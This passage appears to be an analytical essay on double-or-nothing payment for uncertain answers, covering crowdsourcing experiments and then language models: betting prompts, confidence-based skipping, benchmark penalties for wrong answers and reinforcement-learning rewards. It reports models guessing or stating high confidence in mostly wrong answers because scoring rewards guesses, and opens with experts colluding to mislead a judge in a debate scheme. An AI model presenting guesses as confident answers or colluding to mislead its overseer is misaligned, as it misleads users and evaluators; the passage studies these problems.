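Cousin_it also worried that on questions with more than two possible answers, Alice and Bob could collude to mislead Judy. Christiano conceded that the scheme needs at least one expert who argues for the truth, and that it is less likely to have one by chance when there are more answers than experts. The scheme relies on some experts wanting to defend the truth because it is true. Judy can improve her chances by inviting more experts, but she then has to make sure they are independent, since one person could control several of them.

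Another reader pointed out that an opponent's willingness to bet is a reason for doubt. Someone who is 99% sure should in theory risk up to $99 to win $1, but this reader wouldn't risk even $80, because a thoughtful opponent who takes the other side may have noticed a mistake. The odds people accept may therefore understate how sure they were before the offer. Christiano hoped such offers would also lead people to check the facts or consult an expert before going to Judy, since she profits from their disagreement.

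## Whether it improves the work of paid people

Shah and Zhou tested their payment on Amazon Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. Workers made fewer mistakes than under ordinary pay, at a similar or lower total cost. But the experiments changed both the payment and the choices on the screen, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

### The nine tasks

In five of the nine tasks, workers chose from a list of answers, and in the other four they typed out text or speech. Each task had three versions. The ordinary version had no skip button and paid a fixed bonus for each right answer on a gold-standard question. The second added an "I'm not sure" button and used the multiplicative payment. The third also let workers mark an answer "moderately sure" or "absolutely sure". Each version of each task had 35 workers, for a total of 945 pieces of work.

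The bonuses below, in cents, follow from the rates Shah and Zhou list for the first two versions. Workers also received a fixed 2 to 5 cents per task.

| Task | Questions | Gold-standard questions | Threshold | Largest ordinary bonus | Largest double-or-nothing bonus | Bonus for skipping everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 3 | 0.67 | 15 | 19.9 | 5.9 |
| Licence plates | 18 | 4 | 0.33 | 40 | 50.2 | 0.6 |
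| Dog breeds | 85 | 7 | 0.50 | 56 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| Heads of countries | 20 | 4 | 0.33 | 10 | 20.3 | 0.3 |
| Flags | 126 | 8 | 0.50 | 32 | 51.2 | 0.2 |
| Textures | 24 | 4 | 0.50 | 40 | 49.6 | 3.1 |
| Film certificate | 11 | 2 | 0.33 | 40 | 49.5 | 5.5 |
| Script of a play | 12 | 2 | 0.33 | 40 | 49.5 | 5.5 |
| Audio clips | 10 | 2 | 0.33 | 40 | 49.5 | 5.5 |

A perfect worker earned more under double or nothing in every task, and twice as much in the heads-of-countries task. Total spending didn't rise, because workers lost the whole bonus if they made one mistake on a gold-standard question. In the flags task, a worker who answered every question had to be right about 94% of the time to earn more than under ordinary pay.

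Workers got a much smaller share of the questions they chose to answer wrong than in the ordinary version. Shah and Zhou publish these results as bar charts without numbers, but Zhou has given the reductions for three tasks. Errors fell by 75% on the bridge task, where workers skipped 20% of the photographs. They fell by 60% on the dog task and by 50% on a text transcription task, and workers skipped a quarter of the questions in each.

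In the third version of the bridge task, an answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% if it was right and reduced it to zero if it was wrong. An answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40% if right and halved it if wrong. To get the highest expected payment, a worker should skip a question when their confidence is below 0.56, choose "moderately sure" between 0.56 and 0.83, and choose "absolutely sure" above 0.83. Across the tasks, answers marked with the higher confidence level were right more often, so workers had some idea of what they knew.

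Skipping leaves the payer with fewer labels, so Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes. For each question in the five multiple-choice tasks, they picked 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 workers and took their majority vote, repeating this 1,000 times. In most cases the vote was wrong less often under the new payment than in the ordinary version, and in many cases the error rate was at most half as high. A question that many people skip is also probably hard, so the payer can send it to an expert.

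### The payment or the skip button

One NIPS reviewer thought the most likely explanation was that letting people skip questions improves the data, whatever the payment. Skipping alone could reduce the error rate. Suppose a worker looks at 100 photographs of bridges, gets an average of 2.5 of the first 80 wrong, and has no idea about the other 20. Guessing on those 20 adds an average of 10 mistakes, for an error rate of 12.5%. Skipping them lowers the error rate among the answers to 3.1%, a 75% reduction, without the worker looking at any photograph more carefully.

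The payment may still matter, because someone who earns money only for right answers has no financial reason to press the skip button. A clean test would give everyone the button and vary only the payment. Shah and Zhou told the reviewer that they had run three further experiments, with over 300 workers, comparing fixed and multiplicative payment on the same interface, and that the data differed significantly in each. These were probably the approval-voting experiments described below, in which workers tick several answers. If so, they don't settle what the payment adds to a skip button.

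The nine tasks also give no reason to prefer multiplying payments to adding them. Shah and Zhou write that they wouldn't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to alter the results much, since workers were under the rule only briefly and for little money. Workers may simply have responded to the warning that mistakes were expensive, and additive payment with a similar warning might have worked as well.

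Another reviewer objected that Shah and Zhou had admitted only workers who had at least 95% of their past work approved, although the payment was meant to deter spammers. They replied that with spammers present, their payment would compare even better with ordinary pay, because it pays spammers so little. That is probably true of the cost, but less certain for the quality of the labels, since a spammer who doesn't read the instructions will guess under either payment.

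### Simulated workers

Shah and Zhou also ran simulations with yes-or-no questions, drawing each worker's confidence on each question from one of five probability distributions. They compared workers who answered everything with workers who skipped whenever their confidence was below 0.75, and took a majority vote among three to nine workers. Skipping reduced errors under all five distributions. With five workers, it reduced errors by 9% when confidence was spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and by 86% when workers were always either certain or guessing.

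Skipping improves a majority vote much more when workers are either certain or guessing than when their confidence is spread evenly. In both cases, workers who answer everything are right 75% of the time, so a vote among five of them is wrong 10.4% of the time. If each worker is equally likely to be certain or guessing, the guessers skip and no wrong answers remain. The vote then fails only when all five skip and a coin toss picks the wrong label, which happens 1.6% of the time. If confidence is spread evenly, the workers who skip would have been right 62.5% of the time on average. Losing their votes offsets most of the gain, so the error rate falls only to about 9.5%.

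The other three distributions include confidences below 0.5. On a yes-or-no question, nobody can honestly be less than 50% confident in the answer they prefer, so those results are harder to interpret.

In a second set of simulations, a worker's true chance of being right varied around their confidence with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the results were very similar. (The journal article calls this the chance of error, apparently by mistake, since Shah and Zhou's conference paper sets the chance of error to one minus the confidence.) But this noise makes workers overconfident about as often as underconfident. If the guessers in the earlier example all felt 80% sure, they would answer every question, and the error rate would go back to 10.4%.

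The simulations assume that workers skip exactly when the payer wants them to, so they estimate the benefit of honest skipping but do not test whether the payment produces it.

### Ticking every possible answer

The approval-voting experiments come closer to testing the payment itself. Each extra option a worker ticks reduces the bonus by a fixed percentage, and a worker who leaves out the right option loses the whole bonus. Shah and colleagues show that workers should add options in order of likelihood, as long as the next one makes up more than that percentage of the total probability ticked, including its own. Suppose the reduction is 20% and a worker gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08. The worker should tick the second option, which makes up 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%, but not the third, which would make up only 13%. Someone who ticks all four options on three gold-standard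 questions keeps 13% of the largest bonus.

Shah and colleagues ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk, in which workers identified languages, animals or textures. They randomly assigned the more than 200 workers in each experiment to one of four conditions. Two conditions used the same approval-voting screen, one with a fixed bonus and the other with the new rule. Workers ticked two or three options in more than 40% of responses, so they seem to have understood the idea.

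The results from the two conditions differed in all three experiments, with p-values from 0.000025 to 0.0062. However, the test measured differences in the number of options ticked and the correctness of the answer together, so a significant result means that at least one of them changed, which could happen without workers making fewer mistakes. The test also treated every response as a separate observation, although responses from one person tend to be alike, so the p-values are probably too small. The experiments are good evidence that payment changes what people tick, but they don't establish that it makes the labels better. Shah and colleagues call them preliminary and suggest that several groups run more detailed ones, since workers may need months to understand a new payment.

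### A second chance to answer

Workers would correct some of their mistakes if they noticed them. *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again* (Shah and Zhou, 2016) proposes letting workers answer a question, see a reference answer that may itself be wrong, and then change their own answer. Workers might guess at first and copy the reference answer later. According to a review for the machine-learning conference ICML, no payment rule can make honesty the best choice at both stages for every level of confidence. Shah and Zhou therefore require an honest first answer only from workers whose confidence exceeds 1/2 by some margin. When they add a condition against paying people who guess and then copy, only one rule gives the smallest possible margin.

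The evidence for this proposal came from simulations in which five workers with a second chance did better than nine without one. A rough calculation suggests that a small improvement would be enough. If workers are wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote among nine is wrong 9.9% of the time. Five workers match that if the second stage lowers their error rate to about 24.5%. This assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but people who copy the same wrong reference will make the same mistake. The reviewer also pointed out that the simulations didn't use the proposed payment. In their reply to the ICML reviewers, Shah and Zhou said they didn't know how often real workers err or correct themselves, so they had tried a wide range of values.

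*An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction* (Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with 196 workers on a Japanese platform, who matched photographs of birds to one of four similar species. Half of the workers saw an answer from a high-scoring worker before their second attempt, and the others could only reconsider. Only the workers who saw an answer became more accurate at the second attempt. They also did better on a final test without help, so they had learned something about the birds and weren't merely copying.

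Everyone in this experiment received about a dollar for finishing, whether their answers were right or wrong. Workers can therefore improve without payment for accuracy if they get useful feedback. However, the gain did not carry over to other, similar tasks in two settings.

### One mistake and no bonus

Multiplicative payment can pay equally good workers very different amounts. Suppose a worker answers all 126 questions and has a 0.95 probability of being right about each flag. The table compares three ways to pay the bonus. The third splits the flags into two tasks, each with four gold-standard questions and half the largest bonus.

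| Payment | Average bonus (cents) | Standard deviation (cents) | Chance of no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 cents per right answer | 30.4 | 2.5 | Almost none |
| Double or nothing, one task | 34.0 | 24.2 | 34% |
| Double or nothing, two tasks | 41.7 | 14.1 | 3% |

With a single task, about a third of these workers would earn only the fixed 4 cents for 126 answers, while the others would earn 55 cents. Which amount they earn depends on which questions the payer happens to check. Splitting the task makes it much rarer for them to earn only the fixed payment, but the payer spends more, and a worker who skips every question earns 3.2 cents instead of 0.2.

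Adding gold-standard questions can increase the variance of a payment that multiplies rewards, although Shah and Zhou write that it reduces the variance. Their claim holds when the payment is an average of separate rewards. For the worker above, with the same largest bonus, the standard deviation rises from 48% of the average bonus with four gold-standard questions to 71% with eight.

Workers in the nine tasks made several positive comments and no negative ones. One wrote, "I am eagerly waiting for your bonus," which suggests that Shah and Zhou collected comments before workers knew what they had earned. If so, the comments show that workers accepted the offer, but they don't show how workers felt after losing the bonus. Feedback in the approval-voting experiments was mostly neutral, with no complaints about the payment. Shah and colleagues hope that higher pay for good work will attract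 experts to crowdsourcing. It might, but a careful person who loses the bonus on their first task could just as easily leave.

### Workers who are too sure of themselves

Overconfident workers are likely to lose the bonus most often, and to be most surprised when they do. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier research finding that crowdsourcing workers often don't know how competent they are. Suppose a worker feels 80% sure of every answer but is right half the time. There are three gold-standard questions, and the largest payment is 80 cents. The table shows amounts in cents.

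| Payment | Worker expects | Worker averages | Chance of nothing | Skipping everything earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double or nothing, *T* = 0.5 | 41 | 10 | 7 in 8 | 10 |
| Double or nothing, *T* = 0.7 | 41 | 10 | 7 in 8 | 27 |
| Additive, *T* = 0.5 | 64 | 40 | 1 in 8 | 40 |
| Additive, *T* = 0.7 | 64 | 40 | 1 in 8 | 56 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the worker's overconfidence costs them nothing on average, because their true accuracy equals the threshold. At 0.7 they would earn more by skipping, but they don't know that. In every row, half the labels the payer receives are wrong.

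Repeated losses could in principle correct the worker's confidence. Someone who really is right 80% of the time gets nothing on 49% of tasks, so they have only about a 3% chance of getting nothing five times in a row. The overconfident worker has a 51% chance of such a run, and should start to doubt themselves after one. But they could instead blame bad luck, a faulty answer key or an unfair payer.

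The overconfident worker would learn faster under additive payment. Shah and Zhou told the NIPS reviewers that any incentive-compatible payment must reveal how many gold-standard questions a worker got right. But their rule does this only for workers who make no mistakes, since one wrong answer earns the same minimum as three. Under additive payment, a worker who answers every question can work out how many they got right from the amount they are paid. By a standard statistical measure (the expected log-likelihood ratio), each task then gives the overconfident worker about twice as much evidence that their accuracy is 50% rather than 80%.

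The experiments give only indirect evidence on whether workers learn in this way. Shah and Zhou didn't follow workers' calibration over time, and Kobayashi and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson paid students in chances of a prize, false reports became more common among those who saw their chance of winning after each round, so experience with a payment doesn't always make people more honest.

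Feedback on individual answers is more promising than a lost bonus, given how the bird-watchers improved. But it would use up some gold-standard questions, because workers who learn which answers the payer checked can share them with other workers. A short practice round with questions that the payer won't use again would avoid this, and Kobayashi and colleagues cite evidence that people do better work after training tasks. If workers also marked how sure they were during practice, the payer could show them how often they were right at each level of confidence before any money was at stake.

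## Whether it works on language models

A double-or-nothing offer to a language model can take the form of a bet described in a prompt, the scoring rule of a test that ranks models, or a reward during training. Only the training reward influences the model the way payment influences a person. During training, a program scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A bet in a prompt changes only the text the model reads, and the model can't spend its winnings. A test score mostly influences the companies that build models and decide which version to release.

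### Betting with pretend coins

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the control runs, the predictors only answered yes or no. In the betting runs, they started with a million "LLMCoin", staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each answer at even money, and were instructed to maximise their coins. Each predictor did three runs of each kind, which gave 5,400 predictions per condition, and saw the results after each of the four rounds.

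Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be chance with nine runs per condition (p = 0.089). Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points with bets and 2.9 points without. But the betting runs started four points lower, so part of their larger gain was catching up.

The size of the stakes was more informative.

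| Stake (coins) | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The bets paid even money, so a player who only wants to maximise expected coins would like to stake the full 100,000 on every prediction with a confidence above 1/2. But the stakes in a round could not add up to more than the player's current coins. A million coins cover about ten full stakes, and each round had 150 predictions, so the player should put nearly everything on the ten surest predictions and the minimum of one coin on each of the others.

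A large stake then shows that a prediction is among the surest in its round, but it doesn't give a probability. If ten predictions in a round have a confidence of 0.99, another with 0.95 gets a single coin. In a round of harder questions, a confidence of 0.7 might get the full 100,000.

The models didn't bet this way. About four fifths of their stakes were between 1,001 and 40,000 coins, and in one run Qwen 3 Max Thinking staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round. The models finished with 6.7 million coins on average. A bettor who divided all their coins each round among bets that the four strongest models would be right would have finished with about 12.6 million. Like the stakes of cautious people, the models' stakes were still informative, but a reader can't work out a probability from them without knowing how each model's stake depends on its confidence.

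Two features of the experiment probably make the stakes look more informative than they were. First, the predictors had 4.3 million coins on average by the last round, so they could bet more when their predictions were also most accurate. Second, four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two managed 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the predictors were. A predictor could therefore place accurate large bets just by learning which models were strong, without judging any question. A better test would compare stakes within a single round and for a single model. Todasco also didn't ask the control group how sure it was, so the experiment can't show whether bets reveal more than a plain question would.

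### Skipping when unsure

A prompt can also let a model skip a question without mentioning coins. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested in four phases whether models use their own confidence to decide when to skip. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option, after using separate questions to adjust these probabilities to match the model's accuracy.

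In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to skip, and got 63.7% right. In the second phase, it could also choose a fifth option to skip, and the prompt included the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry". It skipped 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would skip, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or subject matter. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer or skip.

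GPT-4o gave 637 right answers when it had to answer every question and 300 when it could skip, so roughly 60% of the answers it held back would have been right. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, skipping lowered its total from 274 points to 166, so it was more cautious than a double-or-nothing offer would reward. But the prompt didn't specify a penalty for mistakes, so it didn't define a correct threshold for skipping.

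The third phase tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to skip a question, by changing the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted its average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added the resulting pattern while the model worked on new questions. Normally it skipped 28.2% of them. It skipped 7.0% with the pattern added at full strength and 66.5% with the pattern reversed.

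The intervention clearly controlled skipping, but it may not have isolated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the skip option, so the pattern may partly encode a tendency to skip. Skipping also did a poor job of filtering out Gemma's wrong answers. At the most cautious setting, 59% of its answers were right, and about half of the additional answers it gave at the boldest setting were right.

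The fourth phase comes closest to a double-or-nothing offer with a chosen *T*. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o skipped more as the threshold rose, but it did not use the threshold as stated. The formula that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its choices gives the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or skip:

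| Threshold in the prompt | Confidence at which GPT-4o answered half the time |
|---|---|
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 99% |

A payer who wants answers with confidence above 50% would therefore lose many with confidence between 50% and 82%. DeepSeek's skipping responded almost equally to its confidence and to the stated threshold, as it should, while Gemma's depended too little on its confidence. Gemma skipped fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% when given the wording used for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most skipping at a threshold of 100%.

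A skip from a model is as ambiguous as a skip from a person whose attitude to risk the payer doesn't know. But the payer can give the same model a thousand questions with known answers, measure its real cut-off and change the stated threshold to compensate. The correction applies only to that model and that wording.

### Scores that rank models

Most tests give models no reason to skip. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so a guess never scores less than a skip. The tenth, WildBench, gives "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

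The paper argues for adding a stated threshold and a matching penalty for mistakes to established tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate test of guessing has little influence while the main rankings still reward guesses. Stating the threshold also makes the ranking fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does best when the penalty is small, and a model that often declines to answer does best when it is large. If the question states the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

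An examiner can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's answers are accurate enough at each. The paper calls this property behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which is convenient for long answers with many possible phrasings. But a model can pass this check by skipping nearly every question, so the examiner also has to look at the score or at how many questions the model answered.

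*AA-Omniscience* uses right-minus-wrong marking, with a fixed penalty of one point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues drew its questions from 42 topics in six fields. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, argued that marking without a penalty encourages models to attempt every question and laboratories to train them to do so. The company limited this argument to factual questions, because in programming an attempt that might fail can still be useful. At the time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

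The penalty can change how models rank. An Artificial Analysis leaderboard from earlier in 2026 listed Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort as the most accurate model, with 67% of questions right and a score of 43. Those figures imply it got about 24% wrong and skipped 9%. GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 44 with fewer right answers, so it must also have made fewer mistakes.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or skips. In November 2026 the company reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its figures from late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also depends on the effort setting, since Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort.

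A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. The table shows two invented models on 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 52 | −2 |
| Careful | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 48 | 42 |

About four in five of the bold model's answers are right, and it scores highest when the penalty for a mistake is one point. When the penalty is four points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.8, it scores slightly worse than a model that skips every question.

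The rate is also a poor measure of honesty. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.6 on each of 100 questions. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it should answer them all, for an expected 20 points. Its hallucination rate is then 100%, because it never skips. Skipping every question would reduce the rate to zero but earn no points. Very small models can have low rates for this reason. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest on the earlier leaderboard, at 1%, presumably because it declined most questions. The rate is useful alongside accuracy, but a developer who tried only to lower it would end up with a model that answers nothing.

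### Rewards for right, wrong and skipped answers

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with TruthRL, which uses the simplest training reward. TruthRL gives a model 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a skip, the same marks as *AA-Omniscience*. This trains the model to answer only when its confidence is above 1/2, so a user who wanted a threshold of 0.9 would need another model, trained with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers.

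An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, was meant to avoid this by stating a random threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty to match. But the trained model behaved almost the same at every threshold. The researchers who tested it attributed this to noise from training with many thresholds at once, and others had argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle every attitude to risk. He et al. found a simpler explanation in GRPO, the widely used training algorithm behind the method.

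GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, a group of eight might contain four wrong answers and four skips.

| Stated threshold | Reward for a wrong answer | Reward for a skip | Distance from the average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
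| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −9 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |

In any group with only two kinds of outcome, the division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one, so the model learns equally strongly from both. If all eight responses have the same outcome, the model learns nothing from the group. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and skips preserve some information about the size of the penalty, and these were rare. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

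He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few prompts with high thresholds could then dominate training. Multiplying every reward by 1 − *T* fixes this without changing when the model should answer. A right answer then earns 1 − *T* and a wrong one loses *T*. However, this makes the gap between right and wrong 1 at every threshold, and the model again failed to distinguish between thresholds. They solved this by starting training with the full penalties and gradually moving to the scaled ones.

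Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, were trained on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions using a method called RLEC. When the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of test questions the smaller model skipped rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL or Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed as the threshold rose. A single model can therefore learn to follow a stated threshold, at least roughly, though 81% is well short of the 90% requested.

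On difficult problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the trained model responded to changes in the threshold as small as one percentage point. Its accuracy generally met the stated threshold up to 0.95, although it was trained only on thresholds up to 0.90. As the threshold rose from low values, the answers it dropped were at first mostly wrong, and it kept nearly all its right ones.

### Rewards for a stated probability

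Another approach trains the model to give both an answer and a confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, introduced one such method, RLCR. As He and colleagues describe it, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that states 0.7 earns 0.91 if right and loses 0.49 if wrong.

He and colleagues prove that this reward is twice the total from applying the stated confidence to every threshold *T* between 0 and 1, where a right answer earns 1 − *T* and a wrong one earns −*T*. That total is the payoff from the bundle of double-or-nothing offers behind the quadratic score. The two methods therefore reward the same behaviour, but RLEC trains the model on one randomly chosen offer at a time, while RLCR scores it on all of them at once.

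The next table compares them with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the stated threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The score is the average reward (1 − *T*, −*T* or 0 for each question) over the same thresholds. For RLCR, He and colleagues counted an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold.

| Model and training | Accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall | Score |
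|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4 billion, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Both methods improved the score without making the models noticeably worse at answering. A model that knew 64% of the answers and skipped only the questions it didn't know would score 0.35, so there is still room for improvement. He and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small differences between RLCR and RLEC could be due to chance.

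The smaller RLCR model's shortfall of 0.090 probably reflects caution rather than overconfidence. He and colleagues counted a model's accuracy as zero at any threshold where it answered nothing, so a model that met every threshold up to 0.8 and answered nothing at 0.9 would have a shortfall of 0.9/10, or 0.090. The smaller model had that shortfall on four of the eight tests, so it apparently never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more on them, and the quadratic reward didn't push it towards extreme confidence there.

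The RLCR model also stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, although its instructions allowed any number of decimals. A user who raised the threshold from 0.82 to 0.88 would therefore get the same answers. These coarse steps matter little to someone who needs only one threshold. Because the model states its confidence as a number, one response can also serve users with different thresholds, an advantage RLEC lacks.

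A logarithmic reward would be harder to use in this kind of training because its penalty for confident mistakes has no limit. He et al. had the same difficulty with their penalties when the threshold was close to 1.

### Training the model or training a checker

The logarithmic score works well when the trainer uses it on a separate checker that never writes answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training the model itself to answer or skip, using Qwen3-14B. Twelve runs trained the model itself, with rewards of 1 − *T* for a right answer, −*T* for a wrong one and 0 for skipping. Another three left the model unchanged and trained a checker, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, to estimate the probability that each of the original model's answers was right. The checker was trained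 with the cross-entropy penalty, which is the logarithmic score. It released an answer only if this estimate, after a correction based on separate questions, was above *T*.

The table gives results on 2,000 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA test, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The model trained to skip is the best of four versions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Score per question |
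|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in the prompt | 45% | 34% | 21% | −0.141 |
| Model trained to skip | 22% | 6% | 72% | 0.009 |
| Trained checker | 26% | 4% | 69% | 0.042 |
| Skipping everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Training the model cut its wrong answers by more than four fifths but also halved its right ones. That was a worthwhile trade at these thresholds, where a wrong answer loses two to six times as much as a right one gains, but the model still did barely better than if it had skipped every question. The checker skipped almost as often as the trained model, yet it let through more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The trained model's main weakness was therefore its choice of which questions to skip, and making it answer more often wouldn't have helped much.

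The trained model also barely responded to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, it answered only about two percentage points fewer questions. A version whose reward ignored the stated threshold and always used 0.75 changed by the same amount. This agrees with He and colleagues' tests, in which the scaled rewards also failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. Terven and colleagues used those rewards from the start, though they did not divide by the standard deviation. The model may also have had too little practice, since it had only 504 training questions.

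Penalizing mistakes at all still made a large difference. In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues trained the same model either with a penalty that depended on the threshold or with a reward for right answers alone. The penalty raised the score on TriviaQA by 0.17 per question, to 0.034. The differences among their later versions were much smaller and changed direction between training runs.

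The twelve runs that trained the model took 23.7 hours in total, while the three that trained the checker took 1.9 hours. The comparison isn't quite even, because the checker learned from four times as many questions. Someone with a modest budget would still do better to start with a checker, if they can accept an extra step each time the model answers.

### New subjects

Neither approach stayed calibrated when the questions changed. Terven and colleagues also tested their models on 500 questions from NQ-Open, which people had typed into a search engine. Every method scored below zero, so skipping every question would have been better. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the checker's answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. At 0.85, the limit was 15%, and 34% were wrong.

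Some of those errors came from the marking. The program counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer after minor changes in formatting. A person using suggestions from ChatGPT reviewed a sample that included 62 answers marked wrong, and found that 40 of the 62 were right. The sample wasn't random, so the proportion doesn't apply to the whole test. With the corrected marks, the checker's score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to say whether it does better or worse than staying silent. If the marking is faulty during training, the model loses reward for right answers in an unexpected form and learns to skip questions it knows.

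He and colleagues found a similar weakness with facts. They trained their models on mathematics and on questions about supplied passages, then tested them on *AA-Omniscience* and SimpleQA-Verified, which require recalling obscure facts. After RLEC training, the larger model could correctly answer only about 8% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions. It learned to skip more than half of them at the higher thresholds, but the answers it still gave were right only about 9% of the time on average (calculated from its shortfall), so it was skipping almost at random.

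| Larger model | Score on mathematics (MATH-500) | Score on *AA-Omniscience* | Score on SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.329 | −0.198 | −0.309 |
| RLCR | 0.360 | −0.173 | −0.311 |
| RLEC | 0.353 | −0.015 | −0.132 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, RLCR did no better than ordinary training. Its low score means the model stated high confidence in most of its answers, though about nine in ten were wrong. The smaller RLCR model, which avoided high confidence elsewhere, scored −0.094 on the same test. The quadratic reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly on the training questions, but it doesn't train the model to detect when it can't answer a question about an obscure date.

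These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones can correctly answer far more of the questions in such tests. But a user who relies on a stated threshold should still check it on the kind of questions they plan to ask. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to see whether at least about 80% of the answers given at a threshold of 0.8 are right, and whether the model is skipping questions it could have answered.
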